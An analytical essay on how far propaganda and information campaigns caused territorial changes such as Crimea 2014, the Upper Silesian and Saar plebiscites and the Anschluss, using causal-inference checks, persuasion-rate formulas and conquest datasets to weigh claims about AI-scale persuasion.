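# How much information campaigns caused past territorial changes, and what that implies for AI persuasion

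## What it would mean for a campaign to cause a territorial change

An information campaign is an organised effort to change what a population believes or wants. It may be open or covert, and true or false. It is an influence operation when a foreign state runs or commissions it, usually while hiding its role. A territorial change is a transfer of control over land and its people from one state to another or to a new state. Propaganda has accompanied most modern annexations, in which a state takes territory and declares it its own, and most secessions, in which part of a state leaves to form a new one or join another. Writers have often said that the propaganda caused the change.

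Russia's annexation of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, in early 2014 is the best-known recent example, and analysts explain it in two ways. Darczewska (2014), in *The Anatomy of Russian Information Warfare*, presented it as a demonstration of what information warfare can achieve, arguing that Crimea did not resist because Russian-speaking Ukrainians, whom Moscow's messages had prepared, joined the takeover themselves. Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine*, a study for the US Army, attributed the annexation to soldiers, who held the Crimean parliament more than two weeks before the referendum on joining Russia. They judged the information campaign "no more than a minor contributor" to a conventional seizure. General Philip Breedlove, then NATO's top commander, can be quoted in support of either view. Powerbase's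 *Information Warfare*, a wiki entry, quotes him speaking in September 2014 of "the most amazing information warfare blitzkrieg we have ever seen", but his account of Crimea in the Atlantic Council's *The Meaning of Russia's Military Campaign Against Ukraine* starts with regular and covert forces already in place. Both sides accept that Russia used broadcasts and troops, but they disagree about what would have happened without the broadcasts.

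People now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. They argue that software able to write tailored messages for millions of people at little cost could change beliefs "on a population-wide level" (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*). Applied to territory, the claim means that whoever controls such software could persuade a population to leave one state and join another, or shift the political allegiance of a whole people.

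### The chain from message to border

For a campaign to move a border by persuading the inhabitants, five things have to happen in turn. People must come across the message. Some of them must change their minds. They must then act on their new views by voting, often in a plebiscite (a popular vote on which state a territory should belong to), or by joining protests, strikes or armed groups. The existing government must give up control of the land or lose it in a fight. Finally, other states must accept the new state or border, which is called recognition.

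Campaigns can fail at any of these points, and many fail at the start. During the 2016 US election, Russia's state-backed Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter, but one percent of users saw 70 percent of their content. Schroeder and colleagues, who are among those most worried about AI, report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so votes are not the only measure of its success.

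The later steps depend on people whom a mass campaign may never reach. *Who Counts?* (Griffiths, 2017) describes two routes to independence for a secessionist movement. It can persuade its home state to let it go, in which case recognition almost always follows, or it can persuade foreign governments to put pressure on the home state or to recognise the new state without its consent. The home state's veto is the biggest obstacle, and a government's willingness to lift it depends heavily on the precedent that would set. Britain was prepared to let Scotland leave because no English region was likely to follow. Spain had less room to let Catalonia leave because the Basque Country might have followed. The same majority for independence could therefore produce a new state in Scotland but a stand-off in Catalonia.

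If each of the five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, a campaign would complete the full sequence about once in 32 attempts. This figure is only an illustration, since the real odds differ by step and place, but it shows why evidence that a message changed some minds falls far short of showing that it moved a border.

A state with an army can also skip most of the chain. In a fait accompli, it seizes territory without first issuing a threat and bets that the other side will not fight to get it back. Any vote or effort to persuade the inhabitants comes after the seizure.

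A territory's inhabitants are only one possible audience for a campaign. Another is the attacker's own public, whose approval makes a seizure politically easier. Kofman and colleagues found that the Russian public was the main audience in 2014 and Crimeans a secondary one. A campaign can also target the other side's army and officials, as when Russian denials left Kyiv unsure what Moscow intended and afraid that a response would bring a wider invasion. Foreign governments are another audience, and some of them took the same denials as a sign that Moscow wanted a settlement. Such deception may matter a great deal in the first week of a crisis without changing what any inhabitant wants. Success with foreign audiences also has limits. In the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, Georgia won the world's sympathy but Russia took the ground, according to *per Concordiam*'s *From Georgia to Crimea*.

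### Four roles a campaign can play

When we say a campaign caused a territorial change, we are making a claim about what would have happened without the campaign. There are four possibilities, and the campaign plays a different role in each.

A campaign was a necessary cause if the territorial change would not have happened without it. A necessary cause may not be sufficient. For example, a secession might have failed without the votes a campaign supplied, but still have needed a government willing to honour them. A campaign was a contributing cause if, without it, the change would have been less likely, come later, cost more or covered less land. A campaign serves as justification after the fact when it defends a change that soldiers or officials have already made. It may then help the new rulers keep the territory, but it cannot explain how they gained it. The remaining role is accompaniment,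 where the campaign ran alongside events that would have gone the same way without it.

One campaign can play several of these roles with different audiences or at different times. Darczewska, who credits information warfare with Crimea's lack of resistance, also describes the disinformation that followed the occupation as an attempt to cover gaps in Moscow's case for annexing it. That later disinformation served as justification, so her causal claim has to rest on the effects of the earlier messages.

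Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2014 without Russian television. Scholars with only a few cases routinely imagine a case without the supposed cause, but the political scientist James Fearon observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that the standing of this procedure was unclear. Studying one case closely does not remove the difficulty. Wang (2026) discusses process tracing, in which researchers collect detailed observations from one case to support or overturn a proposed mechanism, and points out that a causal claim about a single case still seems to need evidence about what did not happen. Scripts, budgets and fake accounts can prove that someone ran a campaign and what they hoped for, but cannot by themselves prove that it worked.

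An essay from the University at Buffalo notes that people who run influence operations hide their aims, disguise their tools and do not report their results, so the most effective campaigns may go undetected. This is a serious problem for research on elections or general public mood, but less of one for territory, because a border cannot move in secret. Researchers can start from the list of territorial changes and look for campaigns behind each one, instead of starting from the campaigns that investigators happened to catch.

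### Four checks on a causal claim

In the absence of a rerun, four checks help to decide which role a campaign played.

To judge a campaign's effect, we need to know people's predispositions, the leanings they had before they encountered its message. If most inhabitants already favoured the change, a campaign for it mostly addressed people who agreed, and a large majority in a later vote is weak evidence of the campaign's influence. Where they exist, surveys and election results from before the campaign are the best evidence of these predispositions.

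If troops held the ground before anyone voted, or a treaty conference drew the border, then force or officials decided the outcome, however much public opinion had shifted. The campaign may still have influenced the soldiers or the diplomats, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

A shift in opinion can only have caused a territorial change if it came first. Support that rises only afterward may reflect fear, adjustment to new rulers, or the new rulers' control of the media. An earlier shift is weaker evidence of a campaign's effect than it seems, because other events are usually happening at the same time. Kofman and colleagues traced the turning points in Crimean opinion to mistakes by the new government in Kyiv, which Russian media then exploited.

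The strongest check is therefore a comparison with a similar place, or similar people, that the campaign did not reach. Before the British election of 1997, several newspapers switched their support to the Labour Party. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, describe how the political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz compared the change in Labour voting among readers of those papers with the change among similar people who did not read them. The method assumes that Labour voting would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the papers had not switched. It is one kind of natural experiment, a study that uses an accident, such as where a radio signal happened to reach, in place of random assignment. Comparisons are rarely this clean for annexations, because an invading army tends to arrive in the same places as its broadcasts.

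A campaign was plausibly necessary for a territorial change if inhabitants were divided beforehand, their opinion shifted before the change, their votes or protests decided it, and a comparable place outside the campaign's reach stayed as it was. The less fully a case meets these conditions, the more likely the campaign had only a small effect, was used to justify the result, or merely accompanied it.

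### Measuring persuasion

Economists have a standard measure for the second and third links of the chain, the step from hearing a message to acting on it. It is the persuasion rate: the share of people not already convinced whom exposure to a message convinces. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of advertising, election campaigns and news media that had reported their results in incompatible ways. The formula is

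f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where f is the persuasion rate in percent. T is the treatment group, such as people in towns where a channel is available, and C is the control group, such as people in towns without it. The symbols yT and yC stand for the share of each group that does what the message urges, for instance voting for a particular party. The symbols eT and eC stand for the share of each group that actually received the message. Finally, y0 is the share that would have done the same thing with no message at all. Researchers often cannot observe y0 and substitute yC, which is a fair approximation if few people in the control group heard the message or if its effect was small.

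Suppose a separatist radio station covers one province and not its neighbour. Half the people in the first province listen and nobody in the second does, so the exposure gap is 50 points. In a vote on secession, 43 percent of the first province and 40 percent of the second vote to leave, a gap of 3 points. If 40 percent of the first province would have voted to leave without the station, then f = 100 × 0.03/0.50 × 1/0.60 = 10 percent. Equivalently, out of every 100 people in the first province, 60 would not otherwise have voted to leave, 30 of those listened, and 3 of the 30 changed their vote.

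The two corrections can make a large difference. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of get-out-the-vote mailings that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the target group received one, and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 percent. A message can therefore have a high persuasion rate but little effect on the vote total if it reaches few people who could still be persuaded.

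Jun and Lee also define a backward persuasion rate, which is the share of exposed people who did what the message urged but would not have done so without it. In the radio example, out of 100 listeners, 40 would have voted to leave regardless and 6 more did so because of the broadcasts, so the backward rate is 6 out of 46, or about 13 percent. This applies the idea of a necessary cause to individual voters, and it shows that most of a campaign's apparent followers can be people who would have acted the same way without it. The calculation assumes that the broadcasts dissuaded nobody from voting to leave.

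In an earlier paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), the same two economists, Jun and Lee, show that the usual formula equals the true rate only under restrictive assumptions, chiefly that the message works equally well on everyone. But people choose what to listen to, so those who listen may respond differently from those who don't. In the radio example, half the province never tuned in, and the data don't show how those people would have reacted. Using only the vote shares and audience shares, Jun and Lee's bounds put the rate for the whole population anywhere between 5 and 88 percent. According to the abstract of the published version, the usual measure often overstates the causal rate. A figure of 10 percent is best read as an estimate for people like those who listened.

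Even taken at face value, that rate would change the result of a plebiscite only if support started in a narrow range just below half. Suppose every voter hears the message, it persuades 10 percent of those not already in favor, and a simple majority wins. Support that starts at 40 percent rises to 46 percent and loses. To win, it must start above 44.4 percent, or above 47.4 percent if only half the voters hear the message. These thresholds leave out any opposing campaign, which would narrow the range further.

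## Counting how territory has changed hands since 1918

Since 1918, states have taken land from one another mostly by using soldiers rather than by persuading the inhabitants. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has produced the most detailed counts of these seizures.

### Three ways to take land

In the slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) compared a state that wants its neighbour's land to an armed robber facing a man with a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over (coercion), or grab it (a fait accompli). Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990. Germany used coercion in 1938 to obtain the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Russia's seizure of Crimea was a fait accompli.

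In a fait accompli, the attacker takes land hoping to avoid a war, so the method only suits limited aims. It often depends on surprise. The attacker doesn't need a credible threat to take the land, but one helps it keep the land afterwards.

*By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman 2017) sorted cases largely by how much the attacker tried to take. It treated attempts to conquer whole states as brute force, attempts to conquer small parts of a state ("land grabs") as faits accomplis, and territory that a state gave up under threat as coercion. It counted 112 land grabs that seized territory between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to cede territory in the same period.

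That ratio of more than eight to one overstates the difference, because an attacker can seize land and then lose it. In *What the History of Modern Conquest Tells Us*, an essay on the border crisis between China and India, Altman (2020) reported that about half of attackers still held the land when the initial crisis ended, and about 40 percent held it a decade later. At those rates, roughly 56 of the 112 land grabs would have outlasted the initial crisis and 45 would have lasted ten years. Even if all 13 ceded territories stayed with their new owners, lasting seizures would still outnumber cessions by more than three to one.

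The count also misses governments that gave up territory because of a private warning. And an army that occupies land implicitly threatens anyone who tries to take it back, so many faits accomplis include some coercion. Correcting for either problem would move cases between force and threats, but would not turn them into cases where the inhabitants chose a new state.

### Smaller targets with fewer people

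*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. This finding disputes the view of many scholars that a norm against taking territory made conquest rare after 1945 and almost ended it after 1975. Altman's essay on China and India counts four attempts on entire countries since the Second World War and 66 seizures of part of a country, or a little under one a year.

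Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large territories. More recent attackers have tended to seize a small area and then try to avoid war, and they have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison. From about 1990, most land grabs bypassed the defender's military positions, and only about one in three of those operations killed anyone. Islands were frequent targets. By 2018 Altman had counted 36 island grabs since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war.

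This trend is strong evidence that states don't usually gain land by winning over its residents. An uninhabited reef has no one to persuade, and a high mountain valley has few people. Crimea had more than two million, so the record of reefs and border valleys is a poor guide to what Russian broadcasts achieved there.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* counts 175 conquest attempts up to 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College. This total covers conquest attempts in general, while the 112 covers only land grabs by fait accompli, so it is not an update of that figure. The book finds that the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest, and that miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars since 1945.

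### What a campaign could add to a seizure

A count of how territory was taken cannot show that propaganda was useless, because a case is classed as a fait accompli even if an information campaign made the seizure easier by confusing the defenders or dividing their government.

A simple calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose the land is worth V to the attacker, a failed attempt costs C, and the chance of keeping the land is p. The seizure is worth trying if

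pV > (1 − p)C

An attacker with an even chance of success, roughly the historical rate, gains on average only if the loss from failure would be smaller than the value of the land. If a campaign raised the chance to 60 percent, the attacker would gain on average even if that loss were almost one and a half times the land's value. Some seizures would then happen only because of the campaign, even though soldiers would carry out all of them.

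Information campaigns aimed at keeping foreign armies away probably add little, because those armies usually stay away anyway. According to Altman, no third party fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab in the century before 2018. Campaigns might do more to discourage sanctions or arms shipments, which outside states use more readily.

The defending state is a more promising target for an information campaign because it has to decide quickly whether to fight. When Chinese troops advanced into Ladakh, on India's disputed border with China, in 2020, Altman set out India's options. The least aggressive was to tolerate the loss while trying to dampen public discontent. A campaign that reduced public anger, or made people unsure what had happened, could make it easier for a government to choose this option.

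To find out whether information campaigns help, researchers would need to record which land grabs followed one and compare how often attackers kept the land with and without a campaign. The comparison would still be imperfect, because states that run such campaigns may also prepare their armies better.

### Seizing land in order to be seen

Most targets are small, which raises the question of why states take the risk. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argued that neither the material nor the ethnic value of disputed land explains most escalation since 1945. In their view, actors more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", as when military officers take small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially where the army has a lot of political power. Altman and Lee tested this by statistically analyzing territorial disputes from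 1965 to 2000 and examining every conquest attempt since 1945. They concluded that officers' ambitions play an important role, which leaves room for other motives.

If they are right, an officer or a government may sometimes take land for the publicity, which reverses the usual account of states using propaganda to gain land. The finding on ethnic value also gives reason to doubt governments that say they seized a place to rescue their kin. In many cases, that claim may be a justification for a decision made for other reasons.

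Politicians can have similar incentives. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, found that growing domestic turbulence leads to land grabs. Its case studies include the Falklands and the 1963 Sand War between Morocco and Algeria. Propaganda could still be a cause in such cases if it had taught the public to reward politicians for seizing land. But domestic turbulence does not explain every land grab. Altman found little evidence that China had used the Ladakh crisis to rally opinion at home, and thought Indian road-building near the border might have provoked the crisis.

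### The changes that these counts leave out

Altman's data cover states taking land from other states, so they leave out most of the ways new states have appeared. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. Some of the added members, such as Italy and Japan, were existing states that joined late, but most were former colonies or parts of larger states that broke up. Persuasion had more chance to matter in these cases, because independence movements needed supporters at home and sympathy abroad. A count of land grabs therefore omits many of the cases most favourable to the claim that campaigns cause territorial change.

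Agreed transfers are also missing. In 2015, for example, India and Bangladesh exchanged 162 enclaves, small pockets of one country's land inside the other.

*Territorial Changes, 1816–1996* (Tir, Schafer and colleagues, 1998) is a broader dataset that includes both peaceful and violent changes. It lists 817 changes involving at least one state, or about 4.5 a year, compared with about 1.3 a year for Altman's land grabs and coerced cessions combined. The gap is only a rough sign that most territory changed hands in other ways, because the periods differ and the longer one includes the colonial expansion of the nineteenth century. Correlates of War's *Territorial Change (v6)* (2019) extends the series to 2018. It lists who gained and lost each territory, the date and the type of exchange, but its description does not mention whether the inhabitants voted. Researchers would have to add that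 information to work out what share of changes went through a popular vote.

Disputes between governments also involve a lot of diplomacy. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project counts a territorial claim only when official representatives of at least two states explicitly claim the same land. It found 372 claimed territories worldwide between 1816 and 2001. Its data on how governments handled these claims cover 122 territories in the Americas and Western Europe. Governments and mediators made 1,004 attempts to settle those claims peacefully, compared with 205 disputes that involved the threat, display or use of force. Officials rather than inhabitants conducted the talks, and many must have failed, since governments often tried several times over the same territory.

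### Recognition and the popular vote

A movement with overwhelming support among the inhabitants may still not get the recognition it needs if the home state doesn't consent. Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, declared independence in 1991 and ran its own government. In 2001 about 97 percent of its voters approved a constitution that affirmed independence, but no member of the United Nations recognised it for more than three decades after the declaration. In Iraq's Kurdistan region, about 93 percent voted for independence in September 2017. Within a month, Iraqi forces retook the disputed city of Kirkuk, and no Kurdish state followed.

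When governments agree to respect a vote, the closer the vote, the more easily a campaign could have changed the result. Rearranging the earlier formula gives how persuasive a campaign must have been to turn defeat into victory. The table assumes that every voter heard the campaign and that support without it would have been exactly at the level needed to win.

| Vote | In favour | Needed | Would-be opponents the campaign must have converted |
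|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland joins Canada, 1948 | 52.3% | 50% | about 5% |
| Eritrea leaves Ethiopia, 1993 | 99.8% | 50% | more than 99% |
| Montenegro leaves its union with Serbia, 2006 | 55.5% | 55% | about 1% |
| South Sudan leaves Sudan, 2011 | 98.8% | 50% | about 98% |

A campaign could have decided the Montenegro vote by winning over one in ninety of the people who would otherwise have voted against independence, and the campaign for union with Canada could have decided the Newfoundland vote by winning over one in twenty of its opponents. No plausible campaign could have decided the votes in Eritrea or South Sudan. These four votes illustrate the range of margins but not how often votes are close. Some close votes leave the border unchanged, as in Quebec in 1995, when 49.4 percent voted for sovereignty.

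One-sided votes often come after war or negotiation has largely settled the outcome. Eritrean fighters had controlled their territory for two years before the 1993 vote, and South Sudan voted under a peace agreement that ended a long civil war. A campaign may have mattered earlier, by bringing recruits or money to the armed movement, but the vote itself is a poor measure of that effect. The Saar's 1935 vote to rejoin Germany was also one-sided, with about 90 percent in favour, but it took place amid Nazi propaganda and intimidation.

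## Historians on annexations and plebiscites, 1898 to 1955

The Saar vote is one of several cases in which people have credited propaganda with moving a border. Others are the war of 1898, when the United States took islands from Spain; the 1921 vote in Upper Silesia; and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. Historians know enough about these cases to ask what people wanted beforehand, who controlled the territory, when opinion changed and whether any comparison is available.

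### The yellow press and the war of 1898

In the 1890s the New York newspaper owners William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer competed for readers with sensational stories, a style that critics called yellow journalism. They often covered Cuba, where rebels had been fighting Spanish rule since 1895. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 men. Many papers blamed Spain, and the United States went to war in April. The peace treaty gave the United States control of Cuba, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. The Library of Congress' *The Spanish American War and the Yellow Press* (2024) repeats the popular account that the yellow press inflamed a dispute over a mysterious explosion and pushed the country into the war.

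The usual evidence is a telegram in which Hearst supposedly told an illustrator in Cuba that he would supply the war if the illustrator supplied the pictures. The story comes from a memoir by the reporter James Creelman. Nobody has found the telegram, Hearst denied sending it, and Cuba was already at war.

The media historian W. Joseph Campbell (2010), in *War, the ‘apex of yellow journalism’?*, called the claim that yellow journalism caused the Spanish-American War a myth, as he had in a book nine years earlier. His reasons, quoted in *Yellow journalism did not cause the Spanish-American War* (2019), are that newspapers did not start the Cuban rebellion or create the dispute between Washington and Madrid over Spain's harsh rule, and that there is no evidence President William McKinley's administration looked to the yellow press for guidance on foreign policy. The timing also supports Campbell.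 Newspapers ran lurid coverage of Cuba for about three years before the war, which began two months after the USS Maine exploded.

His argument is stronger against the claim that the press alone caused the war than against the claim that it was one of several causes. McKinley could ignore Hearst's paper and still feel pressure from voters and congressmen who read it. National Geographic (2019) also holds responsible the conservative newspapers, business journals, book publishers and film-makers who joined in the demand for war. *An enabling environment* (2006) used agenda-setting research, which studies how news coverage affects the issues people consider important. It rejected the claim that the yellow press started the war, but found that sensational and conservative papers together created conditions that made going to war easier. There were no opinion polls in 1898, so the study had to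 reconstruct public opinion indirectly, and it could not observe what would have happened with calmer newspapers.

The press may have had its greatest influence through its coverage of the sinking of the *Maine*. According to PolitiFact, the cause is still disputed, and Spain had little reason to attack an American ship. Papers that treated Spanish guilt as settled went beyond the evidence.

The press may have helped cause the war with Spain, but that does not explain why the United States kept Spain's islands. Nearly all the coverage was about Cuba, which Congress had ruled out annexing before the fighting began. The Spanish garrison on Guam had not heard about the war when an American cruiser arrived to capture the island. Filipino leaders declared independence in June 1898 and fought American rule from February 1899. No campaign had persuaded any of these people to change countries. Naval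 victories and the peace negotiations decided who got the islands.

The story has lasted partly because it serves as a warning about new media. In 2018 Senator Ted Cruz brought up Hearst while attacking the power of Facebook and other technology companies. Campbell (2018) objected in *Hearst, Ted Cruz, and the myth of war-mongering ‘yellow journalism’* that Cruz was repeating a myth.

### Two campaigns in Upper Silesia

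Upper Silesia is a better test of persuasion because its inhabitants voted. It was a coal and steel region in eastern Germany with a large Polish-speaking population. According to F. Gregory Campbell's *The Struggle for Upper Silesia, 1919-1922* (1970), the first draft of the Versailles Treaty gave all of it to Poland, but the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, insisted on a plebiscite. An Allied commission took charge of the region in February 1920 and held the vote on 20 March 1921.

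The treaty forbade both governments to influence the result, according to the publisher's description of Tooley's *National Identity and Weimar Germany*, but both tried to. *Silesia at the Crossroads* (Rodriguez 2019) describes the two campaigns. The main German league had more than 100 local groups and 10,000 to 12,000 agents. The Polish commissariat, led by Wojciech Korfanty, a former member of the German parliament, employed nearly 1,000 people in 27 departments. Each side published newspapers, posters, pamphlets and its own satirical magazine. German propaganda emphasized jobs, prosperity and the disorder of the new Polish state. Polish propaganda promised freedom from Prussian oppression and portrayed Germans as Protestants, although about 90 percent of the region was Catholic.

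Germany won the Upper Silesian plebiscite with 59.6 percent of nearly 1.2 million votes, on a turnout of 97.5 percent, although 57 percent of Upper Silesians had given Polish as their mother tongue in the 1910 census. Polish newspapers blamed "outvoters", people born in the region who had moved away and came back to vote. But the Polish delegation at Versailles had asked for them to be included, expecting them to choose Poland. Rodriguez calculates that even if all 191,154 outvoters had voted for Germany, it would still have won about 52 percent without their votes.

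On that extreme assumption, Poland took about 48 percent of the residents' votes, well short of 57 percent. If the voters resembled the census population, at least one Polish speaker in six therefore chose Germany. The true share was probably higher, since some outvoters must have chosen Poland and some German speakers may have too. In the rural district around the western town of Oppeln, 76 percent of people spoke Polish but only 30 percent of voters chose Poland. Rodriguez infers that about 60 percent of Polish speakers there voted for Germany, but outvoters made up a little over a fifth of the district's electorate, so the figure for residents may be nearer half.

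Historians no longer see these voters as Poles misled by propaganda. Karch, in *Plebiscites and Postwar Legitimacy*, argues that national identity, where people had one, was only one consideration among many, and that the propaganda often stressed material and social benefits more than language. Karch's *Nation and Loyalty in a German-Polish Borderland*, a study of the Oppeln area, describes villagers who spoke the local Slavic dialect and prayed in Polish but had long attended German schools and looked for work in a German economy. Many had fought loyally in the Prussian army. Tooley's research focuses on what the new German republic did to keep Upper Silesia, including its use of covert force. His article *German Political Violence and the Border Plebiscite in Upper Silesia, 1919–1921* (1988) traces a payment of ten million marks in January 1921 for a "special police". Long-standing ties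 to Germany, economic arguments and organised pressure are therefore all possible causes of the German victory.

One piece of evidence does suggest that opinion moved during the campaign. In local elections in November 1919, Polish parties won 76 percent of the council seats in the rural district around Beuthen and 75 percent around Kattowitz, two cities in the industrial east. Sixteen months later Poland received 59 and 55 percent of the votes there. But shares of seats can differ from shares of votes, and the 1919 election was not a vote on which country should have the territory. The German commissioner had called it hoping that his own Social Democrats would win, and F. Gregory Campbell describes it as a failed attempt to identify Germany with socialism. Between the two votes Poland also nearly lost a war to Soviet Russia, and Polish paramilitaries seized the industrial area for several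 days in August 1920. Either event could also have changed minds.

We can't observe how Upper Silesia would have voted without the campaigns. The nearest comparisons are the plebiscites of July 1920 in Allenstein and Marienwerder, two other districts that Germany and Poland both claimed, where the propaganda was less intense. Germany won 98 percent of the vote in Allenstein and 92 percent in Marienwerder. So the heaviest campaign accompanied the closest result, probably because governments spend most where they think the outcome is in doubt. To have turned a Polish majority into a German one in Upper Silesia, the German campaign would have had to convert about 19 percent of those who would otherwise have voted for Poland, on top of cancelling out Korfanty's efforts.

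#### The vote and the border

The vote did not settle the border. Under the treaty, the Allies had to consider the result in each commune, or municipality, along with geography and economics, and Poland had won many communes in the industrial east. The British and Italian commissioners proposed a line that gave Poland under a quarter of the population, while the French commissioner wanted Poland to have the whole industrial area. On the night of 2 May 1921, about 40,000 Polish insurgents began to occupy the disputed land. Korfanty launched the uprising because he feared losing the coalfields, and Rodriguez calls it a fait accompli. After weeks of fighting between the insurgents and German paramilitaries, the Allies regained control and passed the decision to the League of Nations, which gave Poland 32 percent of the territory, 47 percent of the people and about three quarters of the coal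 production. *Fatal violence in Upper Silesia, 1918–1922* puts deaths over the whole period at a little under 4,000.

Propaganda could have mattered more to this border than the overall result suggests. In the evenly divided communes of the industrial area, persuading a few dozen voters could have changed which side won, and the diplomats were counting the communes each side won. Nobody has shown that this changed the border, and the diplomats also had to consider an armed uprising and each mine's coal output.

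Two years of propaganda did not produce lasting loyalties either. In 1926, German parties won 42 percent of the votes in local elections in the Polish part of Upper Silesia, where only about 13 percent of the population spoke German. In the village of Wilcza Górna, 72 percent voted for Poland in 1921, and 77 percent voted for German parties in 1926. Rodriguez interprets this as a protest against the new government in Warsaw, which threatened the region's autonomy. On the German side of the border, Karch found that by 1932 many more Polish speakers were voting for Hitler than for the Polish party. The border drawn by the League stayed in place even though political allegiance could change greatly within five years.

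### The Saar in 1935 and 1955

The Saar, a coal district next to France, had a much clearer leaning. Under the Versailles Treaty, the League governed it for fifteen years while France ran the mines, and the inhabitants then chose between Germany, France and continued League rule. Most were Germans, and Cavendish notes a "rooted hostility to France" in *The Saar plebiscite*. Before 1933, almost every party wanted to return to Germany.

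Most Saar voters did not want Nazi rule. In the 1932 election to the Saar's advisory council, Hitler's party took just under 7 percent, against about 43 percent for the Catholic Centre Party and about a third for the Communists and Social Democrats combined. After Hitler came to power, the two left-wing parties began to argue for continued League rule until Germany was free of him, while Catholics were divided. The question in the campaign was therefore whether fear of Hitler would outweigh attachment to Germany.

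The German government created and generously funded the Deutsche Front, a coalition that absorbed the local Centre Party. German radio stations broadcast into the Saar. German History in Documents and Images' *Ballot for the Saarland Referendum* describes countless rallies to bring the Saar "home to the Reich", and the International Institute of Social History's *European Referendum* describes "an avalanche of propaganda" built around a song that declared the Saar German for ever. Pro-German newspapers printed pictures of Soviet atrocities to appeal to Catholic fears of communism.

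The Deutsche Front also used threats. Its militias went door to door asking people to sign pledges, sympathetic police officers kept lists of opponents, and people who voted against returning to Germany could expect to lose their jobs or pensions. *Saar Plebiscite*, a report in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* of February 1935, quotes a correspondent who found hardly any posters for League rule in the territory, and none in some districts. It also states that an anti-Nazi rally three weeks before the report was written drew an estimated 50,000 people, which is more than voted for League rule.

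Sarah Wambaugh, an American authority on plebiscites who worked for the League's Plebiscite Commission, recorded complaints of a Nazi "reign of terror" from local opponents and the foreign press. In June 1934 Hitler's men murdered two prominent Catholic leaders in Germany, and crowds attended a requiem mass for them in the Saar. Wambaugh judged that the odds were then even and that the Church could decide the outcome. In November more than seventy priests founded an organisation that urged people to vote against return while the Nazis ruled Germany. One of its mottoes was "for return to Germany, but not to Hitler Germany". The bishops responsible for the Saar, however, backed return.

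In the Saar plebiscite of 13 January 1935, 90.7 percent voted for Germany, 8.9 percent for League of Nations rule and 0.4 percent for France. The League had sent 3,300 foreign troops, there was almost no violence on the day, and voters seem to have trusted the secrecy of the ballot. The result surprised both neutral observers and the Nazis.

If Wambaugh was right about the summer of 1934, support for Germany rose by about forty percentage points in six months, an extraordinary success for propaganda and terror. Guenter Lewy, who studied the Catholic clergy's part in the vote, thought that proper supervision could have produced a different result. Alternatively, the summer's protests may have misled observers, because Catholics who loathed Hitler still intended to vote for Germany. No one polled the Saarlanders, so the historical record from 1934 cannot show which explanation is right.

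#### The same question without the Nazis

After the Second World War, France again detached the Saar from Germany and tied the territory's economy to its own. The local government of Johannes Hoffmann, who had edited an anti-Nazi Catholic newspaper there in 1934, refused to allow pro-German parties. In 1954 France and West Germany agreed on a statute that would put the Saar under European supervision, subject to a referendum. Hoffmann and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, both urged people to accept it. The pro-German parties became legal only about three months before the vote. On 23 October 1955 the Saarlanders rejected the statute by about 68 to 32 percent, on a turnout of about 97 percent. The territory joined West Germany at the start of 1957.

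The Saar's votes in 1935 and 1955 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any of these cases. In 1955 the local government, France and the West German chancellor all opposed the option that led to Germany, and voters faced no Nazi militia, yet a clear majority again chose it. This is strong evidence that the 1935 majority did not depend on Nazi methods.

The 23-point gap between the two results gives a rough idea of the share of voters who could have gone either way, but it does not measure the effect of Nazi propaganda and terror, because the votes differed in other ways. Going by the normal turnover of an electorate in twenty years, a third of the voters of 1955 had not been old enough to vote in 1935. By 1955 West Germany was a prosperous democracy, and the ballot offered a statute rather than a choice of country. The pro-German parties also campaigned vigorously that year,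 largely against Hoffmann personally.

### Austria: soldiers first, then the vote

In the Anschluss, Germany annexed Austria before holding a vote on union, whereas in the Saar the vote came first. On 9 March 1938 the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, announced a plebiscite on independence, to be held on the 13th. Hitler threatened to invade, Schuschnigg cancelled the vote and resigned, and German troops crossed the border on the 12th without resistance. A law united the two countries the next day. Austrians voted on 10 April, and the official result was 99.7 percent in favour.

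The April campaign therefore cannot have caused the annexation, but served to justify it afterwards. The authorities had already arrested thousands of opponents and barred Jews from voting. The ballot paper had a much larger circle for "yes" than for "no". Austria's Catholic bishops endorsed the union, as did Karl Renner, a former Social Democratic chancellor.

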